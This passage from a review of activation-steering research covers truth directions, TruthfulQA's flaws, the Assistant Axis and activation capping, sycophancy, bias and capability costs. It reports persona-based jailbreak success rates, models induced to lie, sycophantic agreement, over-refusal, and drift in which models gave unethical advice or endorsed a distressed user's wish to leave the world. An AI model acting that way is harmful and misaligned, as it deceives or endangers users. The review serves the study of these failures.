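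Zhan and colleagues also select heads with a non-linear method, and they steer each head in proportion to how well its activations separate true answers from false ones. Their most important finding is that the original method made newer models less accurate. Multiple-choice accuracy fell from 40.2% to 24.5% on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and from 38.6% to 36.7% on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Their own version raised it to 44.4% and 42.1%, respectively. They suspect that the original fails because these models use grouped-query attention, in which several heads share part of their computation.

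In *IDEEA*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) changed the direction instead. They sorted each head's activations on true answers into a few clusters, did the same for false answers, and paired the true clusters with the false ones to get several directions per head. During generation, one version of the method uses the direction closest to the head's current activation. The table compares this version with the original method on written answers.

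| Model | True, unsteered (%) | True, original method (%) | Combined score, unsteered | Combined score, original method | Combined score, IDEEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 93.7 | 95.7 | 56.7 | 50.9 | 78.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 89.1 | 94.9 | 68.9 | 68.1 | 81.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 81.8 | 86.8 | 77.7 | 81.0 | 79.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 84.3 | 88.4 | 70.6 | 75.2 | 79.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 85.3 | 86.1 | 58.5 | 77.0 | 74.9 |
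| Gemma 2 2B | 88.6 | 90.4 | 27.9 | 46.3 | 57.2 |

The original method raised the share of true answers on all six models, but it lowered the combined score for truth and informativeness on the two Llama models. The biggest improvements in that score had little to do with truth. For example, steering mostly made Gemma 2 9B more willing to answer. Its share of informative answers rose from 73% to 91%, while its share of true answers rose by less than one point.

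Wang and colleagues think that a single direction can push a model into refusing, because refusing is one of several ways to answer truthfully and chat models do it easily. Their own breakdown for Llama 2 7B doesn't fit this explanation well. Under the original method, uninformative answers rose from 37% to 45% of the total, but refusals fell from 37% to 31%, so the extra uninformative answers must have been vague or otherwise off the point.

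Zhan and colleagues also scored written answers. On Qwen2.5, they found that the original method lowered the combined score from 17.2 to 14.8, whereas Wang and colleagues found that it raised the score. Tuning may explain part of the difference, since Wang and colleagues chose the strength separately for each model, from values between 2 and 6. But the results also differ for the unsteered model. Zhan and colleagues used GPT-5 mini as the judge and rated 23% of its answers informative. Wang and colleagues put six examples in the prompt, used a judge fine-tuned for this benchmark, and rated 86% informative. Scores from different papers are therefore not comparable, and only the change within one experiment means much.

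Papers on other methods also report gains. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026), which borrows techniques from control engineering, reports an increase of about 17% in Llama 3 8B's combined score, with more than 96% of answers still informative. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) reports gains on Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 2B, but it used only 81 questions to both build and test the vectors.

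All of these models date from 2023 or 2024 and have at most nine billion weights. Even without steering, they give a much higher share of true answers than LLaMA-7B did, so steering has less to correct.

### What a gain on TruthfulQA is worth

TruthfulQA has several known weaknesses. In *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* (2025), Evans, Chua and Lin, two of whom helped create the benchmark, stress that it covers only a narrow part of truthfulness. A model that stops repeating superstitions may still invent citations. An outside checker disagreed with 7% of a sample of the reference answers in 2021, and *HalluLens* (2025) notes that some are wrong or out of date. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) reports evidence that the questions have leaked into training data.

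The multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA allows shortcuts. TurnTrout (2025), in *Gaming TruthfulQA*, calculated that simple rules could reach 79.6% accuracy without seeing the question. One rule is to pick the odd one out, because several false options often paraphrase each other. This matters little for the experiments above, because they score each answer separately and the model never sees the options together. Evans and colleagues still released a version with one true and one false answer per question. Models scored similarly on both versions, which suggests that most had not been exploiting the shortcut.

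A more serious problem for steering is that true and false answers differ in style. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on six surface features of the answers, such as length, hedging words and the number of negations. It picked out true answers in the new version with 68.9% accuracy without seeing the questions. Negation mattered most. According to the paper's project page, a quarter of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones.

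If true answers contain more negations than false ones, the difference between their mean activations will include the model's representation of negation, and adding that difference to the model's activations may just push it towards answering "no". On a benchmark about misconceptions, "no" is often the right answer, so this could raise the score without making the model more truthful elsewhere.

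Namjoo and colleagues found that classifiers pick up such cues. They trained linear classifiers on the internal representations of nine models and tested them on 131 new pairs in which the false answer had the negations and hedges. The classifier for Llama 3.2 3B was right only 26.7% of the time, far worse than guessing. Training on 476 pairs with most of the style differences removed raised this to 45.0%. On pairs with natural wording, though, the two training sets gave similar results (63.4% and 61.1%). The experiment tested classifiers, not steering, so it is still unclear how much of the gain from steering comes from style.

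*Safetywashing* (2024) raises the possibility that truthfulness benchmarks merely track general ability. Evans and colleagues accept that the most capable models now tend to score highest, whereas in 2021 they tended to score lowest. This weakens comparisons between models more than it weakens tests of steering, which compare the same model with and without steering and so hold its knowledge fixed.

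### Is there one truth direction?

Adding the same vector to every answer makes sense only if the model represents truth in roughly the same way across topics. The evidence for this is strongest for simple statements of fact. Marks and Tegmark (2024) found that directions learned from true and false statements carry over to other topics and sentence structures. In *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026), models labelled statements as true or false, and adding a difference-in-means vector flipped the label in almost all cases, except in a Qwen model. This shows that the direction influences the model's verdict, at least at the layer and strength that worked best.

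Negation was an early sign of trouble, because classifiers trained on plain statements failed on negated ones. Bürger and colleagues (2024) explained this with two directions. One, g, represents truth in general. The other, q, represents truth too, but switches sign when the statement contains "not". Write t = 1 for a true statement and t = −1 for a false one, and leave out everything else in the activation:

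- plain statement: t(g + q)
- negated statement: t(g − q)

A probe trained on plain statements learns the direction g + q. If g and q are perpendicular, a negated statement projects onto it as t(|g|² − |q|²), where |g| and |q| are their lengths. The probe works on negated statements if g is longer, does no better than chance if the lengths are equal, and gets every answer backwards if q is longer.

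All three cases seem to occur within one model. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France." Between layers 4 and 10, the probes classified nearly all such sentences correctly and nearly all their negated versions incorrectly. In these layers, q explained far more of the variation related to truth than g did. The two were about equal at layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied. By the middle layers, g dominated and the probes handled negation well.

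The evidence for a general truth direction is stronger in later layers, but only for facts that the model can recall. Poulis and colleagues also tested sums such as "(37 + 15) − 4 = 48" and statements that required counting cities. For these, probes could detect truth only in later layers, and the directions stabilised less clearly from one layer to the next. Probes generalised much less well when a statement took a few steps to check. Asking the model to judge correctness also changed the direction, and could make probes for factual statements generalise better.

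Other results also suggest that models represent truth along several directions rather than one. Ying and colleagues (2026) found that probes generalise poorly between empirical, logical and fictional truth. Li and colleagues had already found that a second probe, at right angles to the first, still beat chance. Models probably have a fairly general direction for remembered facts but no single direction for every kind of truth. Most of this work concerns statements given to the model, not text it generates.

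### Which false answers can steering correct?

A model may give a false answer because it lacks the relevant information, fails to use information it has, or deliberately misreports it. Steering is much better suited to some of these cases than to others.

Li and colleagues designed their method for models that contain correct information but don't use it in their answers. They relied on a gap of 40 percentage points between the accuracy of probes and the accuracy of LLaMA-7B's written answers. That gap probably overstates how much correct information the model contains, since classifying ready-made answers is easier than writing one, and surface style helps with the classification.

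Sycophancy is a cleaner case, because a model that abandons a correct answer under pressure has already shown that it can produce it. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) found that steering attention heads in Gemma 3 (2025) and Llama 3.2 made the models less likely to give up correct answers when a user challenged them, and that this worked better than steering the MLP layers.

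*Steer2Edit* (2026) turns steering vectors into edits of individual components. The gains in truthfulness came mainly from editing attention heads, and in several models, most of the edits weakened heads that promoted false answers. This suggests that if a popular misconception is overriding a correct answer, weakening the heads that promote it may be enough for the model to answer correctly.

Steering can't supply knowledge that a model lacks, because a constant vector is the same for every question and can't contain the fact that each one needs. At best it makes the model more willing to admit ignorance, which TruthfulQA counts as true but uninformative. It can also make the model less willing to do so. Zhan and colleagues asked Qwen2.5 for the name of the villainous gremlin in the film *Gremlins*, who is called Stripe. The unsteered model had no comment, while the model steered with the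 original method confidently named "Harry Futterman".

Reasoning mistakes appear equally hard to correct by steering. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) describes an experiment on 256 problems that steered heads along directions separating correct from incorrect reasoning. No choice of heads, direction or strength helped consistently. Steering all 22 available heads along the probe direction improved 3 outcomes and worsened 7.

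The evidence on deliberate misreporting is more encouraging, but it comes from artificial cases. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) induced dishonesty in Llama 3.3 70B and then steered against it. Every method tested raised honesty scores, to between about 62 and 77, while the text stayed coherent. The paper repeated the test on the newer Qwen3.6-27B.

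A direction from TruthfulQA may be poorly suited to stopping a model from lying, because it separates true text from false text, and a lying model may represent its statement as false and assert it anyway. *The Point of No Return* (2026) uses a more suitable contrast. It locates the sentence where a model's reasoning commits to deception, then computes the difference between honest and deceptive versions at selected attention heads. Both approaches need examples of the model lying. Researchers can get many by inducing dishonesty, but a developer who only suspects that a model is hiding something may have none.

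## Do these interventions make models safer?

In tests on open models, steering has cut the rate of harmful answers by about half and reduced sycophancy and some measures of social bias. The strongest results come from steering that keeps a model in its usual role as a helpful assistant. The sycophancy and bias results are less impressive than they look, because a score can improve for reasons that have little to do with safety.

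### The Assistant Axis

A model first learns to predict text by all kinds of writers and characters. Later training teaches it to answer as one character, a helpful AI assistant, but it can still slip into others. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction that measures how far a model has moved from the assistant character. They studied the open models Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

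Researchers drew up a list of 275 characters, from editor and consultant to jester and ghost, and wrote five system prompts for each. Every model answered 240 questions under each prompt, and another model judged whether it had taken on the character. The researchers then averaged the activations over the successful responses to get a vector for each character.

The researchers then used principal component analysis, which finds, in order, the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. In all three models, the first direction ran from fantastical characters, such as bards and ghosts, to roles such as reviewer and consultant. The model's default persona lay almost at the end of this range, but much nearer the middle on the next nine directions.

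The Assistant Axis itself is a difference in means:

v = average activation as the default assistant − average of the vectors for fully role-played characters

At the middle layer of each model, it had a cosine similarity above 0.71 with the first principal component. (Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions agree: 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle.)

Steering along the axis changed how the models described themselves. When the researchers told Qwen it was an economist and asked where it came from, it normally replied that a laboratory at Alibaba had developed it. After they steered it away from the assistant end, it named São Paulo as its birthplace. Stronger steering often made Llama and Gemma write mystical, poetic prose.

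Lu and colleagues also steered two models that had not yet been trained as assistants. Pushing these towards the assistant end made them more often describe their purpose as a helpful human job, such as therapist or consultant. The assistant persona therefore seems to build on characters already in the training text.

### When models drift

Lu and colleagues tested whether the persona stays stable in longer conversations by having other AI models play the user for up to 15 turns. They ran 100 conversations on each of four kinds of topic. All three models stayed close to the assistant end while helping with code or writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI.

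The user's latest message explained 53 to 77% of the variation in a model's position on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it had moved since the previous answer. "Drift" may therefore be slightly misleading, since the model seems to respond mainly to the latest message. Emotional or probing conversations contain more messages that pull it away, while practical questions pull it back. In one test, Qwen gave unethical advice while playing a broker of insider information. After several requests for ordinary explanations, it refused the next harmful request in half of the reruns.

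Drift makes harmful answers more likely. Lu and colleagues gave a model one of the 275 roles, asked it an unrelated question and then made a harmful request. The further its first answer lay from the assistant end of the axis, the more often it complied, though the correlation was only moderate (0.39 to 0.52). The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon complied more often, so the axis doesn't distinguish benign characters from dangerous ones.

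A model's persona may be less stable during coding than these short conversations suggest. *ContextEcho* (2026) found persona drift in coding sessions that ran to thousands of steps, and observed it across 23 frontier models from 10 organisations. The drift mainly affected tone and how the models described themselves.

### How activation capping works

Persona-based jailbreaks are prompts that ask a model to play a character willing to help with harm. Steering towards the assistant end made all three models more resistant to them. But it also shifts the activations behind ordinary answers, which risks damaging the model's abilities. Lu and colleagues therefore developed activation capping, which changes an activation only if its projection onto the axis falls below a threshold τ (tau):

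h' = h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0)

If the projection is above τ, the minimum is zero and nothing changes. If it is below, the formula adds just enough of v to raise the projection to τ. Despite its name, the method sets a lower limit. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) reuses the idea and more naturally calls a lower limit a floor and an upper limit a cap.

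Take the earlier example, with h = (3, 1) and v = (0.6, 0.8), where the projection is 2.6. Suppose that the normal range starts at 3. Then min(2.6 − 3, 0) = −0.4, so capping adds 0.4v:

h' = (3 + 0.24, 1 + 0.32) = (3.24, 1.32)

The new projection is 0.6 × 3.24 + 0.8 × 1.32 = 3, which is the threshold. Capping would leave an activation with a projection of 3.5 unchanged, while steering with α = 0.4 would raise the projection to 3.9. Capping can still have side effects when it changes an activation. In that example, it raises politeness, which lay along the first axis, from 3 to 3.24.

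To choose τ, Lu and colleagues measured projections on 912,000 responses, some from the default assistant and others from models prompted to adopt various characters and traits. They tried setting τ at the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, and the 25th gave the best balance between safety and ability. Capping one layer had little useful effect, so they capped 8 of Qwen's 64 layers at once, and 16 of Llama's 80.

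Capping probably alters many ordinary tokens, though most only slightly, because the chosen threshold is close to the average projection of ordinary assistant responses. Anthropic, whose fellowship programme supported the work, may therefore be a little generous in describing capping as a "light-touch" method that leaves most behaviour alone.

### What capping achieved

The main test used 1,100 persona-based jailbreak attempts in 44 categories of harm. Without any intervention, these drew harmful answers 65.3 to 88.5% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 0.5 to 4.5% for the same kinds of question without a jailbreak. Capping reduced the rate of harmful answers by nearly 60% according to Lu and colleagues, or "roughly 50%" in Anthropic's summary. Performance held up on four benchmarks of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence.

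This is a large effect for such a simple change, but more than a quarter of the attempts would still succeed even after a 60% fall. The figure is probably somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose the layers and threshold based on results from the same jailbreaks and benchmarks. They reported capping results for Qwen and Llama, but not for Gemma.

An intervention can look safe because the model refuses more. In the related experiment with constant steering, refusals rose slightly in some models, but most of the improvement came from harmless answers. When asked to play an eco-extremist and suggest ways to disrupt businesses, Llama suggested vandalism without steering, but boycotts and reports to regulators with it. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff* (2026) found that steering aimed directly at over-refusal reduces it.

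Lu and colleagues also replayed a few long conversations with capping. In one, a simulated user came to believe that Qwen was becoming conscious and said relatives were worried. Qwen replied, "You're touching the edges of something real." With capping, it answered more cautiously and steered the user towards healthier behaviour. In another, Llama acted as a distressed user's companion and endorsed the user's wish to leave the world behind. With capping, it identified signs of serious distress and suggested contact with other people.

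These examples show that capping can prevent such failures, but a handful of conversations is too few to estimate how often it does. The researchers also reused the original user messages, so the simulated user could not react to the changed answers, whereas a real user might have pushed harder or calmed down.

Simpler remedies exist for some of these problems. In the simulated conversations of *AI Psychosis* (2026), delusional language tended to increase over time. Adding to the model's prompt an estimate of how delusional the user's last message was curbed this increase. *ContextEcho* found that inserting one exchange of about 78 tokens largely restored the assistant's usual manner. The main experiments on capping did not compare it with prompts like these.

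### Replication and criticism

In November 2026, Yoo, Rozen and Harris independently repeated part of the work on Qwen in 31 languages in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*. They used only 30 roles and 50 questions, but their English axis had a cosine similarity of 0.964 with the published one.

One test of steering used a different jailbreak, which tells the model to play an amoral character, and 315 unsafe requests in each of nine languages. Qwen gave clear and useful help with 51.1% of the requests without steering and 22.9% when steered towards the assistant. This relative fall of 55% is close to the original result for capping, although the steering here was constant.

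The threshold for capping transferred less well. Yoo and colleagues computed the axis in 30 other languages, and its cosine similarity with the English axis ranged from 0.911 for Spanish to 0.378 for Swahili. In all 30, Qwen's default state lay below the threshold set using English. Capping would therefore change its ordinary answers in these languages, and would tend to change them most in those with the least text online. Yoo and colleagues measured only activations here, so it is unclear whether the answers would get worse.

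Steering was less sensitive to language. Steering towards the assistant worked almost as well with the English axis as with each language's own axis. A developer could perhaps use one axis for all languages and set a separate threshold for each language.

It is also unclear how much of the benefit depends on this exact direction. *Many Are My Names* (2026) built a similar axis but used it only to measure the effects of other interventions, and did not treat it as the unique direction of the assistant persona.

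Steering a model towards a well-behaved character can also make it less safe, so a direction's effects need to be tested rather than inferred from its name. *Persona Non Grata* (2026) steered Llama-3.1-8B towards a highly conscientious and agreeable persona. Jailbreaks then succeeded more often than with any other persona tested, including one that combined narcissism, manipulativeness and psychopathy. When the same conscientious persona was set by a prompt instead, it was among the safest. In that model, the direction for conscientiousness pointed partly against the direction for refusal, so strengthening one weakened the other. The result is more surprising because Lu and colleagues found that conscientiousness is typical of the assistant.

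### Sycophancy

Steering against sycophancy usually starts with examples of the behaviour, either pairs of answers or, for the later persona vectors, responses generated from a description of the trait. In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) tried to do without them by reusing character vectors published by Lu and colleagues. They chose three doubting characters (a sceptic, a devil's advocate and a judge), but still needed some data on sycophancy to set the steering strength.

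The test consisted of 300 philosophical questions. In each one, the user states an opinion and the model chooses between two answers, one of which matches it. The main measure compares the probabilities of the two answers:

sycophancy score = log p(agreeing answer) − log p(other answer)

A score of 0 means the model has no preference, and a score of 3 means the agreeing answer is about 20 times as likely as the other. The table shows how each vector changed this score and, in percentage points, the share of agreeing answers. The targeted vector comes from applying contrastive activation addition to about 2,000 pairs of answers.

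| Vector | Gemma 2 27B: score | Gemma 2 27B: agreeing answers | Qwen 3 32B: score | Qwen 3 32B: agreeing answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting value) | 1.01 | 59.7% | 3.00 | 84% |
| Targeted | −0.88 | −8.9 | −1.97 | −20.9 |
| Sceptic | −0.71 | −9.6 | −1.82 | −18.1 |
| Devil's advocate | −0.52 | −8.7 | −2.27 | −16.6 |
| Judge | −0.56 | −9.3 | −1.70 | −4.4 |
| Random (average of ten) | −0.15 | +3.0 | −0.76 | −1.6 |

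On average, the three characters achieved 68% of the targeted vector's reduction in the score on Gemma and 98% on Qwen. Measured by the share of agreeing answers, however, they slightly outperformed the targeted vector on Gemma and achieved only 62% of its effect on Qwen. The judge accounts for much of the gap between the two measures on Qwen. It lowered Qwen's score by 1.70 but its share of agreeing answers by only 4.4 points, because a model that starts with a strong preference for agreeing can lose much of that preference and still agree.

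Random vectors also lowered Qwen's score by 0.76 on average, with wide variation between vectors. Some of the improvement on Qwen may therefore come from disturbing the model in general. The evidence for an effect specific to the intervention is better on Gemma, where random vectors had little effect.

A vector can also reduce sycophancy by making the model disagree with everything. An earlier version of *Playing Devil's Advocate* reported that the doubting characters kept the model accurate when the user was right, and that the targeted vector did not. The later version no longer claims this advantage, because the original keyword-based scoring had marked the model with the targeted vector as hedging when it explicitly agreed that 2 + 2 = 4.

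Kelkar and colleagues then had an AI reviewer grade Qwen's saved answers to eight true and eight false claims. When steered with the sceptic, judge or targeted vector, Qwen gave the correct fact all 16 times, as it did without steering. With the devil's advocate, Qwen gave it 13 times, and the reviewer could not decide on the other three answers. These results are reassuring but limited, because the claims were few and easy and the study did not test general ability.

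The characters' names again did not reliably predict the effects of steering. Steering towards a scientist or a contrarian made Gemma less sycophantic, but Qwen became less sycophantic when steered away from them. Steering towards agreeable characters, such as a peacekeeper, did not reliably increase sycophancy. The Assistant Axis lowered Qwen's sycophancy score by 2.41, more than any vector in the table, but lowered Gemma's by only 0.38.

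The benchmark also may not measure honesty well. Philosophical questions rarely have an agreed answer, so picking the option the user rejects isn't necessarily more honest. The earlier experiments in which steering helped models keep correct answers under pressure tested something closer to the behaviour developers want.

### Social bias

Early work on social bias suggested that a feature's label may not predict its effect. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (October 2024) tested 29 sparse autoencoder features in Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic has since replaced, at steering strengths from −20 to 20. Accuracy on two knowledge tests changed little between −5 and 5 but dropped sharply outside that range.

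Even within the range, the effects were hard to predict. Raising a feature labelled "gender bias awareness" from −5 to 5 increased the model's gender bias score by 10% and its age bias score by 13%. In an example from the *Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"* (Durmus, 2024), the model had to complete a sentence about asking a nurse a question. Without steering, it offered several versions, some with "he" and some with "she". At a strength of 5, it wrote "she" and explained that women have historically dominated nursing.

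Steering political features also affected answers on other topics. Steering a feature for anti-abortion views raised anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while steering one for immigrants taking jobs changed them by only 3.9%. Prompts had similar side effects. The model gave anti-immigration answers 16% of the time when prompted to hold generally pro-abortion-rights views, and 51% of the time when prompted to hold generally anti-abortion ones.

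Two features looked more useful. Strengthening either "neutrality and impartiality" or "multiple perspectives" lowered bias scores in all nine categories of BBQ, a question-answering test for social bias. But Durmus shows that strengthening the neutrality feature also made the model less accurate on the same test, which someone looking only at the bias score would miss. Strengthening the multiple perspectives feature left accuracy about the same, but lowered the overall bias score by only about 3%.

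Later results with steering vectors are more encouraging. In *Shifting Perspectives*, Siddique, Khalid and colleagues computed one vector for each of eight kinds of bias. The vectors outperformed prompting in every comparison and fine-tuning in 12 of 17, and they affected MMLU scores less than the other methods. The researchers tuned the vectors on BBQ, where the average improvement was 12.8%. The improvement was 8.3% on a second benchmark and only 1% on StereoSet, so much of the gain may be specific to BBQ's format or content.

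### How one score can hide a side effect

*The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* (Raedler, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested steering meant to reduce social bias in pretrained models, which have only learned to predict text, and in fine-tuned ones. In the pretrained models, steering suppressed stereotypical outputs, as intended. In the fine-tuned models, it mostly suppressed unrelated outputs, but the difference did not show in aggregate scores. This is troubling because nearly all the models people use are fine-tuned. Raedler and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning concentrates activations in fewer directions, so a vector meant for one behaviour also affects others.

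An invented example shows how an aggregate score can conceal this. Suppose that a model completes 100 sentences, and each completion is stereotypical, anti-stereotypical or unrelated to the sentence. The test rewards relevant answers and an even split between the first two kinds:

score = share of relevant answers × 2 × the smaller group's share of the relevant answers

| | Stereotypical | Anti-stereotypical | Unrelated | Score |
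|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 48 | 32 | 20 | 0.64 |
| Steering that works as intended | 40 | 40 | 20 | 0.80 |
| Steering that suppresses unrelated answers | 60 | 40 | 0 | 0.80 |

Without steering, 80 of every 100 answers are relevant. Of those, 48 are stereotypical and 32 are not, so the smaller group makes up 40% and the score is 0.8 × 2 × 0.4 = 0.64. The intended intervention makes the two groups equal, which raises the score to 0.8 × 2 × 0.5 = 0.80. The other intervention keeps their ratio the same but replaces the unrelated answers with relevant ones, which gives 1 × 2 × 0.4 = 0.80. The scores are equal, but the second intervention increases the number of stereotypical answers from 48 to 60. A developer would notice this only by counting each kind of answer separately.

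## What do they cost in capability and quality of text?

Steering usually weakens some of a model's abilities, and stronger steering weakens them more. The damage is easy to miss because a model can keep its score on one benchmark while getting worse at maths or at writing coherent text. Developers can limit the damage by testing each setting before they use it, but this protects only the abilities they test.

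### Why an added vector can do damage

Braun suggests two reasons why steering can degrade a model's output. The added vector can push activations outside the range that later layers were trained on, and it can carry information unrelated to the target.

Later layers learned to process the activations that real text produces, which fill only part of the activation space. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that a steered activation almost certainly matches none that any prompt could produce. Even a tiny, harmless shift has this effect, because the possible prompts can be listed one by one while activations vary continuously. The result is therefore weak evidence of damage, which should depend on how far the activation ends up from normal ones.

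Xu, Wu and colleagues offer indirect evidence in *Why Steering Works* (2026) that distance matters. They measure the probabilities a model gives to two prewritten answers to the same prompt, such as a positive and a negative restaurant review. The ratio of the probabilities measures the model's preference, and their sum measures its "utility", or ability to give a sensible answer of either kind. If steering changes the probabilities from 2% each to 1.8% for the positive review and 0.2% for the negative one, the model prefers the positive review by nine to one, but its utility halves.

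In Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 7B, preference rose with steering strength and then levelled off, while utility peaked near zero strength and fell in both directions. Xu and colleagues assume that utility falls because activations leave their normal region. Curves based on this assumption fit the data well, but other explanations could produce similar curves. Utility is also a rough measure, since it would fall if the steered model preferred a third, equally sensible review.

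More direct evidence suggests that interventions can also affect information unrelated to their target. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) examined a signal linked to failures of long reasoning on medical questions. About 88% of the signal was shared with directions relevant to the task, and erasing the signal lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points.

A single vector may also work poorly for some inputs. *Curveball Steering* (2026) sorted activations from a corrigibility dataset into clusters and computed a separate steering direction for each cluster. These directions differed substantially from the one computed for the whole dataset. For many inputs, part of the single vector therefore points the wrong way and can only add side effects.

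### How steering can misdirect attention

Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Don't Lose Focus*, traced one kind of damage in detail. To decide how much weight each earlier token gets, an attention head computes a vector called a query for the current token and one called a key for each token it can attend to. Each token's score is the dot product of the query and its key, divided by a constant. The researchers steered the query by adding λr, where r is a direction and λ (lambda) is the strength. The score for token j becomes:

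new score = old score + λ(r·kⱼ)/√d

Here kⱼ is the token's key and d is the number of entries in it. The attention weights depend only on the differences between scores, and the added term changes these differences because it varies with the key. Suppose a head attends to only two tokens, a price in a maths problem with a score of 2 and a filler word with a score of 0. The price gets 88% of the attention and the filler word gets 12%. If steering lowers the first score by 1 and raises the second by 1, each gets 50%.

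On ordinary tasks with about 250 tokens of text, fewer than 30 tokens received 80% of a head's attention. Steering often drew attention away from these tokens, especially at higher strengths. In one example, a model steered towards power-seeking wrote that a maths problem did not give the price of a pizza, although the problem stated it.

Removing the part of the vector most responsible for this shift raised accuracy on maths problems from 22.5% to 66.6% and kept over 95% of the effect on behaviour. Accuracy without steering was 75.2%. This is good evidence that steering queries does much of its damage by misdirecting attention. The explanation is harder to test for the residual stream, because a vector added there changes queries, keys and everything else that later layers compute.

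The damage can also grow with the length of the text. In another test, Llama 3.1 8B had to retrieve a fact hidden in a long document while steering pushed it to put its answer in quotation marks. Steering the queries lowered accuracy from 100% to 99.5% at 1,000 tokens but from 97.8% to 72.6% at 16,000 tokens, a loss that benchmarks with short questions would not show.

### Measuring the disturbance

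Three related measures show how much an intervention disturbs a model's predictions.

Cross-entropy measures how badly a model predicts an existing text. It is the average, over all positions, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. If the model gave two tokens probabilities of 0.5 and 0.125, the negative logarithms are 0.69 and 2.08, and the cross-entropy is 1.39.

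Perplexity puts the same measure on a more intuitive scale by raising e to the power of the cross-entropy, which here gives 4. This means the model predicts the text as well as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. A rise in perplexity on ordinary text usually means steering has made the model worse at predicting language. Some rises are harmless, since a model steered away from toxic language should give toxic text a lower probability, and therefore higher perplexity.

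KL divergence compares the steered model with the original and needs no correct answer. For each possible next token, one multiplies its original probability p by the logarithm of p/q, where q is its probability after steering, and adds up the results:

KL = sum of p × log(p/q)

If steering changes the probabilities of two tokens from 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.6 and 0.4, the KL divergence is 0.8 × log(0.8/0.6) + 0.2 × log(0.2/0.4) = 0.09. This measures how much the predictions changed, but not whether they got worse.

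None of these measures directly tests the quality of text that the model writes. When the model writes, an early mistake becomes part of the text it continues from, so small disturbances can add up. Scoring the model on existing text doesn't capture this buildup, because every prediction follows correct words.

### How large are the losses?

The losses can be severe when researchers choose the strength of an intervention only for its effect on behaviour. *Don't Lose Focus* chose strengths this way for several methods on Llama 3.1 8B. The table shows two of these methods, with benchmark scores averaged over four steering tasks. IFBench tests whether a model follows instructions, ARC-Challenge tests science, HellaSwag tests common sense, and GSM8K tests primary-school maths.

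| Method | TruthfulQA, true × informative (%) | IFBench (%) | ARC-Challenge (%) | HellaSwag (%) | GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 46.1 | 26.2 | 66.3 | 70.5 | 75.2 |
| Contrastive activation addition | 76.8 | 14.5 | 25.0 | 27.5 | 14.0 |
| Inference-Time Intervention | 66.8 | 10.5 | 29.1 | 45.2 | 20.6 |

Contrastive activation addition lowered scores on ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag almost to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. These figures are closer to a worst case than to normal use. For example, the researchers applied Inference-Time Intervention to every attention head, whereas Li and colleagues had selected 48.

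Steering can harm larger models too, though less than smaller ones. *Mind the Performance Gap* (Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues, 2026) tested Auto Steer, a Goodfire tool that picks sparse autoencoder features to match a request such as "be funny". Llama models answered 171 MMLU questions, writing out their reasoning, while being steered towards 14 styles. Accuracy fell from 64% to 46% on the 8B model and from 86% to 73% on the 70B model. Coherence, on a scale up to 5, fell from 4.6 to 2.2 on the 8B model and from 4.9 to 3.9 on the 70B model.

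On the 8B model, accuracy was 61% when steering for concise answers but 32% when steering for humour. The researchers marked responses without a properly labelled answer as wrong, so some of the lost accuracy reflects broken text rather than missing knowledge.

The loss in capability also depends on the steering method. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* compared ways of steering Llama 3.3 70B towards honesty. One kept MMLU accuracy within about 3 points of the original. Another, which acts only on tokens whose activations fall below an honesty threshold, lowered accuracy by 16 points because activations for neutral text also fell below the threshold.

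*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest comparison, testing 23 methods on Gemma 2 2B and 9B with 500 concepts and 11 measures of side effects. For methods with adjustable strength, side effects generally grew as the concept appeared more clearly in the text. In one test on the 9B model, steering with the difference in means raised the concept score by 0.46 on a scale from 0 to 2, but lowered relevance to the instruction by 0.38 and fluency by 0.14. Part of the fall in relevance comes from the task, which requires the model to mention a concept even when it is unrelated to the question.

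Yang and colleagues found that the ranking of methods depended on which side effect they measured. On the 9B model, most rankings agreed fairly well, but the ranking by over-refusal correlated weakly or negatively with most of the others. A developer who picked the method with the best exam score could therefore end up with one that refuses too much.

On the 2B model, weak steering in the positive direction raised MMLU accuracy at some strengths, and reversing the direction removed the gain or turned it into a loss. This suggests that the gain comes from an overlap between the steered concept and something useful for the exam, rather than from small disturbances in general.

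### Choosing a strength within a budget

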